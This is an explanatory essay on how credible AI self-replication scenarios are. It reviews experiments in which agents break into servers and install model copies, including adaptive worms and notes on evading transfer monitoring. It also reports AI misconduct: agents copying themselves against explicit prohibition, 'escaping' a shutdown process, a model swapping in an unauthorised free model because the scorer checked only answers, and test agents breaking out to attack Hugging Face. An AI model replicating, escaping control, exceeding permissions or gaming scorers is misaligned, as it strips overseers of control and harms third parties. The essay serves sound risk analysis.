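# How credible detailed scenarios of AI self-replication are, and how to use scenarios in AI risk

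## What a self-replication scenario is

A self-replication scenario is a story about an AI system that copies itself from computer to computer, keeps running without anyone's permission and ends by doing serious harm. AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits have studied such stories since at least 2023, and in 2026 several groups of researchers acted out parts of them on closed test networks. The details differ from one telling to the next, but most versions fit six steps:

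1. An AI model runs on a computer where nobody supervises it.
2. It gains access to another machine.
3. It installs a working copy of itself there.
4. The copy repeats the process on a third machine, and later copies do likewise.
5. Copies appear faster than people remove them.
6. The growing population does serious harm.

Each step depends on the ones before it. For example, a copy cannot move on to a third machine unless it works on the second. Judging the scenario therefore requires estimating each step's conditional probability, which is how likely the step is given that the earlier ones have happened. In step 5, the population grows only if each copy sets up, on average, more than one further copy before somebody removes it. If the average is below one, the population shrinks, however capable any single copy is.

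Step 1 doesn't specify how the model came to run unsupervised. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the nonprofit Palisade Research, describes two routes. Criminals or governments might release a self-copying agent on purpose, as they already release malicious software, or an agent might start copying itself on its own initiative. A deliberate release depends mainly on the agent's capability, or what it can do if it tries. An agent that starts by itself also needs the propensity, or inclination, to try. Both routes can lead to an uncontrolled AI system, one that keeps running although no person directs it or can readily stop it. "Loss of control" is a stronger term for when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions matter. A few forgotten copies on idle servers would be uncontrolled, but hardly anyone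 would call that a loss of control.

### What a copy consists of

The core of a language model is its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. At two bytes each, 500 billion weights take up a terabyte, about the capacity of a good laptop's disk. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese model that Air and colleagues tested, has 122 billion weights and takes up about 119 gigabytes. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access through an online interface, usually called an API.

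Running a model, which is called inference, means loading its weights into memory and calculating with them again for every token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. This takes a lot of computing power (compute), usually from graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many multiplications at once. The 122-billion-weight Qwen model needed two large data-centre GPUs, which Air and colleagues price at $5 to $8 an hour to rent, while a 27-billion-weight version ran on a single GPU at $1 to $2 an hour. Weaker machines can share the work, but slowly. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* (2026) that Anthropic researchers spread a model of about 26 billion weights over 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, which together produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, a 100-word paragraph takes more than five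 minutes.

A model alone only turns text into text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that passes the model's output to a computer as commands, returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the task ends. The model and harness together make an agent. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site on computer crime, describes agents as programs with access to a user's computer, files and online services, and reports that they are increasingly popular with developers and IT workers. A complete copy of an agent includes the model's weights, the harness and the prompt, the written instructions that give the agent its task. The machine receiving the copy also needs software to run the model.

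Self-replication means that an AI agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine, where the copy can do the same. In reports of experiments, it is easy to overlook whether the new model is the same as the original and whether it can replicate in turn. Air and colleagues counted a run as successful once the new copy answered queries, and scored separately whether it went on to make another. When they tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, those models could not reach their own weights, so they installed Qwen's instead. Similarly, in Anthropic's experiment, the 744-billion-weight model GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each target, according to Tom's Hardware. A model that installs a different one has the skills needed for replication but has not replicated, and the weaker model it installs may be unable to replicate further.

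*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, installing the model on new machines, obtaining the money or compute to run the copies, and persisting on those machines without coming back under human control. Money does not appear in the six steps above, but it belongs to step 2, since an agent can gain access to a machine by renting it as well as by breaking in. For an open-weight model, obtaining the weights means downloading a public file.

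### Four things it resembles

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. The WannaCry worm of 2017 encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain that an ordinary worm exploits a fixed list of weaknesses chosen in advance by its makers, so defenders can stop it by fixing those weaknesses. An AI agent can instead examine each machine, devise an attack to suit it and try another if that fails. An agent that breaks into machines and copies its model onto them is also a worm. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, the post in which Anthropic published its television-box experiment, Zhou and Freeman (2026) treat the weights in that case as part of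 the payload, the cargo that malicious software delivers. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems. That is fair for steps 4 and 5, since worms have spread faster than defenders could respond for decades. The ability to adapt in step 2 is new, but carrying a model makes the worm far larger. WannaCry was a few megabytes, and the larger Qwen model is tens of thousands of times that size.

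People also confuse self-replication with exfiltration, in which an AI system copies its weights out of the company that holds them. The copied file does nothing until a person or an agent loads it onto suitable hardware and starts it, and even then there may only ever be that one copy. Exfiltration would be a necessary early step in a scenario involving a company's closed model, but it plays no part in one involving an open-weight model.

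Self-improvement is also distinct from self-replication. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) describes "recursive self-improvement" as a process in which AI systems build, test and improve themselves. This could happen entirely inside one company's data centre, with every machine under supervision. A system can also replicate a thousand times without getting any better. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) argues that a model that only copies its weight file cannot evolve, because the copies are exact and evolution needs inherited variation. A scenario in which the copies grow steadily more cunning therefore needs another mechanism, such as retraining or changes to the harness, which its author should name.

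The most similar scenario involves an agent that copies only its instructions and memory. Agents that run on OpenClaw, a free harness released in November 2025, get their individual character from a few text files. The 2026 essay *Personality self-replicators* puts these files at about 50 kilobytes, roughly one twenty-millionth the size of a terabyte of model weights. Such an agent reproduces by uploading the files to another server, starting the harness there and continuing to rent a model through a company's API. It could also steal API access. Anthropic calls an agent that runs on stolen credentials an "API-based replicator", according to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*.

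Copying text files is far easier than moving weights. The files can also change from copy to copy, so this kind of replicator could evolve, which exact copying rules out for a plain weight file. Its main weakness is that it depends on a rented model. A company that notices the agent can cut it off, at least until the agent finds another supplier or an open-weight model good enough to replace the first. *Personality self-replicators* compares the likely damage to that of computer viruses and expects this kind of spread to arrive sooner than the copying of weights, with less harm at stake. Evidence about one kind of replicator does not automatically apply to the other. Easy uploads of text files are little evidence that a terabyte of weights could spread unnoticed, and the size of the weights does not hold back agents that never move them.

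### Scenario, forecast, threat model and worst case

Writers on AI risk make four kinds of statement about the future, often within one document. The four examples below are about self-copying AI agents disrupting hospitals. The examples, including their numbers, are invented.

- Scenario: "In March 2027 an agent that a small trading firm has forgotten on a rented server copies itself to a second machine; by May its copies occupy several thousand servers, and in June they overload the systems of a hospital group, which cancels operations for a week."
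- Forecast: "There is a 1 per cent chance that self-copying AI agents will force a hospital group to cancel operations before the end of 2027."
- Threat model: "An unsupervised AI agent could harm hospitals by gaining access to servers, installing copies of itself and using up capacity on which the hospitals depend."
- Worst case: "At the most severe level worth preparing for, self-copying agents would put the computers of half the country's hospitals out of use for two weeks."

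A scenario describes how events could unfold, without claiming that they will. The story about a trading firm that forgets an agent in March 2027 is not mistaken if no firm does so. A forecast says what will happen, with a stated or implied probability, and can be scored afterwards. The scoring takes many forecasts, because almost no single outcome can show that a 1 per cent estimate was wrong. A threat model leaves out the dates and characters and keeps the general mechanism: who or what could cause the harm, and by which steps. One threat model therefore covers thousands of scenarios. The research group Convergence Analysis uses "threat model" more narrowly, for routes to an existential catastrophe such as human extinction, but the mechanism matters for smaller harms as well.

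A worst case describes how severe a risk could be. Planners usually work with a "reasonable worst case", the most severe version of a risk that they still judge realistic enough to prepare for, because an unrestricted worst case has no limit and nobody can budget for it. A hospital can use a reasonable worst case to decide how many days of paper records to plan for, but not to estimate how likely it is to need them.

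The kinds overlap in practice, and readers tend to come away with a stronger claim than the author made. For example, Zhou and Freeman described a threat model in which small AI models spread across household devices. They forecast that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, by the end of 2026 they will match the larger models that completed a simplified replication test. Replicators small enough for such devices, they wrote, "may be possible soon after". TechRadar wrote in its headline that self-replication "is" months away, leaving out both the condition and the "may".

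Scenarios are useful even when nobody knows how likely they are. Convergence Analysis recommends them for AI policy because neither experts nor experienced forecasters have predicted AI developments reliably, so a plan should be tested against several plausible futures. Here, a scenario is plausible if it fits what people know and there is some reason to expect each step, which is a stricter standard than being possible but a looser one than being probable.

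### Where the idea comes from

In the late 1940s, before any self-copying machine existed, the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need to build another like itself. As Hintze summarises his answer, the machine needs a description that it first follows to build the offspring and then copies into it, so that the offspring can reproduce too. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program that reached several thousand of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. It had no destructive payload, but it installed itself on the same machines so many times that they slowed to a standstill. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became the independent evaluator METR, tested whether the model could replicate and gather resources on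 its own, and found it ineffective at both. Later that year the same team tested simple agents on a dozen tasks related to what it called autonomous replication and adaptation, and the agents completed only the easiest.

Models have improved enormously since then, so the 2023 results don't settle what current models can do. A self-replication scenario raises three questions. The first is whether the evidence now supports each of the six steps, and the answer may differ between steps. The second is what the detail adds. The forgotten server and the cancelled operations make the hospital story easier to picture, but not obviously more believable. The third is what a decision can be based on. A government or company might act on a scenario's probability or on the severity of its worst case. It might also look for a robust measure, one that does acceptably well across many different scenarios,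 or agree in advance on a trigger, an observation that sets off a stated response.

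## Whether AI systems can copy themselves

Since late 2024, at least five research groups have tested whether an agent, when told to, can carry out steps 2 to 4 of the scenario, from gaining access to another machine to having its copy do the same. Each group made a different part of the job easy, so their success rates can't be ranked. A 90 per cent rate on one test may reflect an easier task than a 6 per cent rate on another.

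### Installing a copy on a machine the agent can already use

The earliest successes came at step 3. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ordered two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to copy themselves. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine of ten, according to a news report that SoylentNews republished.

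*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the Fudan work to 32 systems, each made of a different open-weight model in the same general-purpose harness. The researchers told each system to copy itself, without giving it a procedure, and ran ten trials with each. A trial succeeded if both the model and the harness ran on the target machine and answered queries. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded in some of their trials. Larger models did better, with the success rate rising from 10 per cent at 14 billion weights to 70 per cent at 123 billion.

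These results surprised people because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently reported that their own models could complete only a few of the sub-tasks involved, and the Fudan models ranked well below those models on public leaderboards. The difference is probably due partly to the harness, whose details the companies had not published, and partly to the task. Pan and colleagues defined self-replication as copying onto a device that the system "has access to", which removes most of step 2. The target device was a container, a sealed-off software environment that behaves like a separate computer, with basic software tools already installed. A trial also counted as a success even if the copy did not make a further copy. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of the 2024 study, points out that the result fell short of the threshold for autonomous replication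 used by the evaluator METR, although the system did copy its weights and harness and work around errors.

RepliBench tested more of the steps in self-replication but never ran the whole process from start to finish. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote 86 tasks in 20 families, covering the four abilities described earlier. With ten tries at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 families. Models were good at obtaining compute, for instance by navigating compute rental websites, and weak at installing copies and keeping them running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

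UK AISI also cautioned that a model able to pass every component task might still fail at the whole job. If a job has ten steps and an agent completes each one 90 per cent of the time, it finishes the job only about 35 per cent of the time, unless it can notice and repair its mistakes. As of December 2026, the Fudan and RepliBench results are out of date, because they cover models from 2024 and early 2025. Neither set of tests combined breaking into a system with making a complete copy of the model.

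### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Palisade Research combined hacking with self-replication. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, an agent on one server had to find a flaw in a web application on another, use it to obtain login details, transfer the weights and harness, and start the copy. The researchers had built each application with a single, easy flaw and no defences, and had left the login details where a successful intruder would find them. They named the target in the prompt and explicitly told the agent to break in and replicate, but did not tell it what the flaw was.

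Many runs ended immediately because the model refused the task. Air and colleagues exclude these runs from their headline rates, which changes the rates a lot for some models.

| Model | Weights it installed | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
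| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0 of 127 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0 of 26 (0%) |
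| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The relevant column depends on who starts the replication. A criminal with an open-weight model can reword the request or retrain the model until it stops refusing, so the rate that excludes refusals is the better guide to a deliberate release. The rate that includes refusals is more relevant when a model's maker has trained it to refuse and nobody is trying to get it to comply.

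The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took nine months. With only 36 runs each, the true rates are uncertain, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 2 to 18 per cent for Opus 4 and about 65 to 90 per cent for Opus 4.6, so chance does not explain the gap. Almost all of the gain came at step 3. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but moved the weights across in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 and produced a working copy in 29. Because the targets were so easy to break into, the figures are weak evidence of whether Claude improved at breaking in.

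The small open-weight models did get better at taking control of the target. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded in 9 of 25 runs, and its successor, which has the same number of weights, succeeded in 25 of 31. Most failures after a successful break-in came from a transfer timing out or from the agent running out of context, the amount of text a model can work with at one time. A better harness can fix both problems without changing the model, and Air and colleagues had not tuned theirs for any particular model.

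In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, gave step 2 a harder test. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and simple internet-connected devices. Each machine had at least one flaw of a kind that attackers exploit in practice. The agent, which used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU, started on one machine with no knowledge of the rest and ran for seven days without human help.

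Over 15 such runs, the agents made 954 attempts on machines. They identified the flaw in 785, took control in 346 and launched a copy in 306, an average of 20.4 machines per run. About two in three attempts failed, most often because the agent chose a sensible attack but wrote faulty code for it. The worm still spread because copies kept returning to difficult machines and shared what they had learned. Three machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. The agents took control of those machines in 41 of 67 attempts by reading public advisories during the run, which a conventional worm could not have done.

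The agents in the Toronto tests relied more on their harness than those in Palisade's tests did. During development, the Toronto agents kept making errors when they installed their own software, so Guan and colleagues wrote tools to package and launch a copy. With those tools, 88 per cent of successful break-ins led to a running copy. The harness also provided guidance on attack techniques when the agent needed it.

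Most of the copies had no model of their own. Only five of the 33 machines were treated as having a GPU, and agents on the others sent their queries to a model elsewhere. To save hardware, the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of GPUs throughout the main experiment, even for those five. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, full installation succeeded in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts. The average of 20.4 machines counts running agents, most of which would have stopped working if every machine hosting a model had gone offline.

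### Copies that make copies

For step 4, Air and colleagues took copies that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had made and set them to attack a second server with a different flaw. The copies succeeded in 9 per cent of runs. Copies from that round then attacked a third server and succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, again excluding refusals. Counting refusals, the attacks on the third server succeeded in 6 of 421 runs, or about 1 per cent.

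These are conditional probabilities, so they multiply. If the first agent succeeds 19 per cent of the time, its copy 9 per cent and the next copy 6 per cent, and each gets a single try, about one starting run in a thousand produces three successive copies. A real agent could try more than once, as the Toronto worm did, which would make the odds much better. The falling rates don't show that the copies had deteriorated, because the copies faced different targets and took control in 94 and 96 per cent of runs, more often than the original agent had managed against its own targets. Most of their failures came, as before, when installing the next copy.

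In most of these runs, the researchers' software restarted the copy and launched its next attack. When the agent had to launch the next attack itself, 2 of 32 runs succeeded with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

The smaller Qwen3.6-27B produced the longest unaided chain. Air and colleagues gave it one prompt on a server in Canada. It copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India, breaking into each through a different flaw, and each new copy launched the next attack. The chain reached four machines, including the first, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers stopped it. They had rented every server, made it vulnerable, fitted it with a suitable GPU and arranged in advance where each copy would find its next target. The run proves that such a chain is possible under those conditions, but one success can't establish how often it would happen.

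The Toronto worm went further, averaging 5.1 generations per run and reaching seven in the longest, with the packaging tools and shared model already in place. The two experiments show that a copy can do what the original did (step 4), at least when somebody has ensured that another weakly defended machine with the right hardware is nearby.

### Household devices

Zhou and Freeman's October 2026 study at Anthropic addressed the difficulty of finding suitable hardware. GPU servers are scarce, but there are millions of poorly secured television boxes and smart appliances. The researchers tested whether a model could set itself up on unfamiliar hardware, whether cheap devices could run a model, and whether an agent could spread across a network of these devices.

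Tom's Hardware reported that a model with 9 billion weights set up the software for running itself on eight of nine types of hardware. Anthropic estimated that this model would take 28 to 51 hours to prepare one new installation at the speeds measured on the television boxes described earlier. It estimated 71 to 150 hours for the larger model that the boxes ran together.

The spreading test used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. The researchers left the devices open without a password, so GLM-5.2 did not have to break in. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) quotes them describing the result as an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 installed a model with 8 billion weights on each device, not a copy of itself.

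Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could carry out the individual steps but could not complete the sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. They also failed to make good use of a larger model's help when they could ask for it. But when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones, according to Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026). No model in the study was both small enough to fit on the devices and able to manage the spread.

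Palisade's Qwen3.6-27B also has fewer than 30 billion weights, yet it broke into a server and copied itself in a third of its runs. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Palisade's agent needed one ordinary server at a time, with a data-centre GPU that could hold the whole model. Anthropic's study therefore doesn't show that small models cannot self-replicate. Nobody has shown a small model doing so on cheap household hardware.

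Anthropic's forecast for small models had a deadline of the end of 2026, which had not passed in early December, and none of the experiments described here settles whether a small model has matched GLM-5.2 yet. Even a model that met the forecast might not replicate. Zhou and Freeman measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many general benchmarks, so a small model could match GLM-5.2 on the index and still fail the spreading test. It would also need days to set up each copy on hardware as slow as the television boxes.

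### Soft targets and large files

Security specialists objected that the researchers had made the targets too easy in several of these experiments. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, who compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less frightening results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, criticized Anthropic's study more harshly. Nolan reports that Kurtzer called the experiment "engineered to succeed", noting that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the instructions told them to spread and that the target machines required no login.

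Air and colleagues acknowledge that real web applications rarely expose login details as theirs did, and that finding reachable, vulnerable GPU servers is likely to be the main bottleneck outside a laboratory. They did not test the search for such servers. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their network was artificial, because every machine had a flaw and none had active defences. They also chose not to give their worm any way to hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the Toronto result as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden, and notes that ordinary measures such as fixing flaws and isolating machines still block the routes it spreads by.

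The objection shows that the success rates can't be applied to the real world, since an 81 per cent rate on a server built to be hacked is very weak evidence of the rate on a bank's server. It is weaker against the broader claim that agents can break into systems nobody prepared for them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments, or while interacting with them, and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

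Those incidents involved companies' closed models, whose weights were not available to copy. The systems that copied themselves in full were open-weight models attacking easy targets. A single system could in principle combine both abilities. Opus 4.6 came close when it installed Qwen's weights, but Qwen is a weaker model. No published experiment has shown an agent breaking into a well-defended machine and leaving a copy as capable as itself.

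The usual reply to the critics is that models are improving quickly. Air and colleagues expect open-weight models to follow the leading closed models, which went from near zero to 33 and 81 per cent within a year. This is a good reply to anyone who doubts that agents can install and start a copy, because most of the improvement came at that stage. It is a weaker reply to the soft-target objection, because success at breaking into easy servers had little room left to rise. In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who did not work on the worm, calls the work a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures soon, a conclusion that doesn't depend on the exact rates.

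A second objection is the size of the files. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, cybersecurity experts argue that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious. Palisade's largest Qwen model is 119 gigabytes, which would take at least 16 minutes to move over a connection of one gigabit per second, and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed.

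How much this matters depends on the victim. A machine needs a large GPU to run a copy, and organisations with such machines often move large models around routinely. Air and colleagues add that some agents, unprompted, downloaded the weights from a public website instead of sending them from the first machine. A defender watching for large transfers between the two servers would have missed that. They also compare the 30 to 60 minutes each replication took with a 2024 figure for how long companies take to detect an intrusion, a median of ten days. But ordinary intrusions seldom involve a 119-gigabyte transfer, so this kind would probably be detected sooner.

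Smaller models weaken the objection further. At two bytes per weight, Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 54 gigabytes, less than half as much as the larger model, and it succeeded more often. The Toronto worm avoided most of the traffic by leaving the model off machines without GPUs. Splitting one model across many household devices increases traffic, because the pieces must exchange data continually. The objection remains strong for the most powerful closed models. Nolan reports that some may have more than 5 trillion weights. At two bytes each, 5 trillion weights take up 10 terabytes, which would take about 22 hours to move over the same one-gigabit connection, and few machines could run a model that large.

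### Evidence from outside laboratories

Zhou and Freeman wrote in October 2026 that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (NDTV, *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*). The closest real events are the break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed, which demonstrate step 2 but not step 3. In its follow-up on the Claude incidents, Anthropic reported that each involved a single instance of the model, which never tried to coordinate with other agents. Palisade's chain crossed three continents, but only on commercial servers that the researchers were renting.

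News reports can make the evidence look stronger than it is. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, Claude agents used self-replicating malware against one another in an Anthropic experiment. The malware replicated in a test, and such malware need not contain a model, so the result doesn't show that AI systems can copy themselves.

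The lack of a confirmed case is better evidence against a large population of copies than against a small one. One copy on a neglected server could run for months without anybody recognising it. Thousands of copies would occupy expensive GPUs and generate heavy traffic, and some of the GPUs' owners would investigate.

The table shows how the work was divided in each experiment. The division in the 2024 Fudan study was much the same as in the 2025 one.

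| Experiment | What the researchers supplied | What they left to the agent | What ran on the new machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2025 (Pan and colleagues) | Access to the target, basic software and an instruction to replicate | Planning the job, moving the weights and harness, installing and starting both | The same model and harness |
| RepliBench, 2025 (Black and colleagues) | Separate tasks, each with its own starting point | One part of the job at a time, such as obtaining compute or installing a model | Varied by task, with no complete run |
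| Palisade, May 2026 (Air and colleagues) | The target's address, a suitable GPU, an easy flaw, exposed login details, no defences and an instruction to break in and replicate | Finding and using the flaw, moving the weights, starting the copy and, in some runs, launching the next attack | For Qwen models, the same model and harness; for Claude and GPT, a Qwen model |
| Toronto, June 2026 (Guan and colleagues) | A flaw on every machine, no active defences, attack guidance, tools for packaging and launching copies and, in the main runs, a shared model | Exploring the network, choosing targets, finding and using flaws, and solving installation problems | The harness; the model as well only in a separate test |
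| Anthropic, October 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | Eight imitation devices without passwords, a separate server for GLM-5.2 and an instruction to spread | Finding the other devices, transferring files and starting a model on each | A much smaller model than GLM-5.2 |

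## Whether AI systems would try to copy themselves

The agents in the last section copied themselves because researchers told them to. Their success rates measure capability, so they don't show whether an agent would copy itself unasked. Step 1 of the scenario, a model running on a computer that nobody supervises, leads to step 2 only if something triggers the agent to act. There are four possible triggers, and each calls for different evidence.

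| How replication starts | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A person orders it | A criminal tells an open-weight model to spread | Models obey the order, and somebody has a reason to give it |
| The agent copies itself as a means to an assigned task | An agent with a large calculation to finish sets up copies to share the work | Agents make copies, or take resources without permission, on tasks that never mention copying |
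| The agent acts to avoid being stopped | An agent learns that its server will close and installs itself elsewhere | Agents copy themselves more often under threat of removal than in trials that are otherwise identical |
| The agent holds a lasting goal of its own | An agent tries to spread whatever job it has | The same aim turns up across unrelated tasks, without pressure and at a cost to the task |

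"Motive" here means the goal of an agent's actions, judged by what it does and by the reasoning that many current models write out before they act. The term doesn't imply that the agent has feelings. Motive matters mainly for the first agent, because a complete copy includes the prompt. Once an agent writes "spread to other machines" into the instructions it passes on, every later copy is told to spread.

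### When a person gives the order

The scenario in which someone deliberately releases a self-replicating agent needs the fewest assumptions about AI, since agents already copy themselves on request and retraining can remove an open-weight model's refusals. The uncertainty is whether people would choose to release one. Somebody who wants to steal data or extort money can already use ordinary malware, which is far smaller and needs no GPU. An agent that carries its own model may be worth the extra effort because it can adapt to each machine, but there is no confirmed case of a criminal releasing one.

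### Copying as a means to a task

An agent with a hard job and limited computing power has an obvious use for more. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video about tests inside four AI companies, gives this as the main reason why a current model might start running agents without permission. In one case it describes, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a problem using GPT-3.5, but the account it was given had no credit left. The agent noted that the scorer checked only the answers, searched the internet for a free model and used that instead. An agent would have the same reason to install a copy of itself on somebody's server, though that goes much further than using a free model.

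In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. They ran each agent as a program on a cluster, a group of machines managed by software that starts and stops copies of a program as demand changes. In the first test, requests piled up and the agent had to bring its load back to a healthy level. The prompt did not mention copying. Three copies were enough, and the researchers counted any more as unneeded. They ran 21 models ten times each, treating three of them as two models apiece, one with extended reasoning on and one with it off.

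Fourteen of the 21 models made unneeded copies in at least one trial, and seven did so in at least half of their trials. Qwen-2.5-72B did so in every trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 completed the task in every trial and never made unneeded copies.

The setup encouraged copying. Only adding copies counted as a solution, and the agent had permission to control the cluster, a manual for operating it and a standard command for changing the number of copies. An engineer with the same job would have added copies too. The count of 14 is therefore better evidence of poor judgement about how many copies to make than of an inclination to multiply. In one trial, Qwen3-8B picked the wrong program and scaled it to ten copies, which is not self-replication. For closed models, a copy consisted of the harness and its settings, and it still used the same model through the company's API.

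A variation on the test is more revealing. The researchers added a clause forbidding the agent to use the cluster's resources, so that making copies now broke a rule. They tried it on four models:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying altogether.
- OpenAI's o4-mini went from copying in nine trials out of ten to two.
- Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched off, still made copies in nine out of ten.
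- Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in all ten, according to the paper's table of results, although its discussion credits both Claude models with obeying.

So some agents will copy themselves to finish a job even when the instructions forbid it. But the prompt left them no permitted way to finish, so they had to either fail or break the rule.

### Under threat of removal

In the second test by Zhang and colleagues, an automated process kept shutting down copies of the agent's service to free up resources. To succeed fully, the agent had to set up a separate group of copies that the process would not shut down, which the paper calls an escape. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a risk report from the same laboratory, presents this test as a new part of its work on self-replication. Its figures for all 21 models are identical to those of Zhang and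 colleagues, so the two publications describe the same experiment.

Eighteen of the 21 models started at least one new copy in some trial, 11 made unneeded copies, and seven escaped at least once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning off, escaped in seven of ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 in five, and Claude Sonnet 4 in four. Gemini 2.5 Flash escaped in only two but had the most copies, 90 over its ten trials. The two Claude models had never made too many copies under heavy load, but now did so in seven and nine of ten trials.

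Liu and colleagues conclude that threats to survival fundamentally change how models behave. Their test cannot show that, because the prompt told the agent that its primary mission was to keep the service available and that it must act if the number of copies fell. An agent that followed instructions but was indifferent to its own survival would have done the same. Some of the excess copying was also a mistake. In one trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a working replacement, saw that the old group was still shrinking, took this for failure and set up another.

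Zhang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by repeating the test with the forbidden resources and adding only one sentence to the prompt, a warning that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. Any difference should therefore come from the threat. With the threat, o4-mini made copies in three trials out of ten instead of two, and the other three models copied as often as before. Zhang and colleagues take the o4-mini result as a sign that survival pressure can override a rule, but one extra trial in ten could easily be chance. They also treat resistance to shutdown, which other researchers have reported in models, as a precursor to copying, but their own comparison gives that idea very little support.

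### The Hugging Face incident

All 21 models in the Shanghai tests date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. The best evidence about newer models comes from an accident in July 2026, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym. In this test, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

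METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote. On 8 July, agents discovered that an internal service for downloading software also let them leave messages for one another. About 1,200 of them used it as a message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack escalated on 11 July and ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

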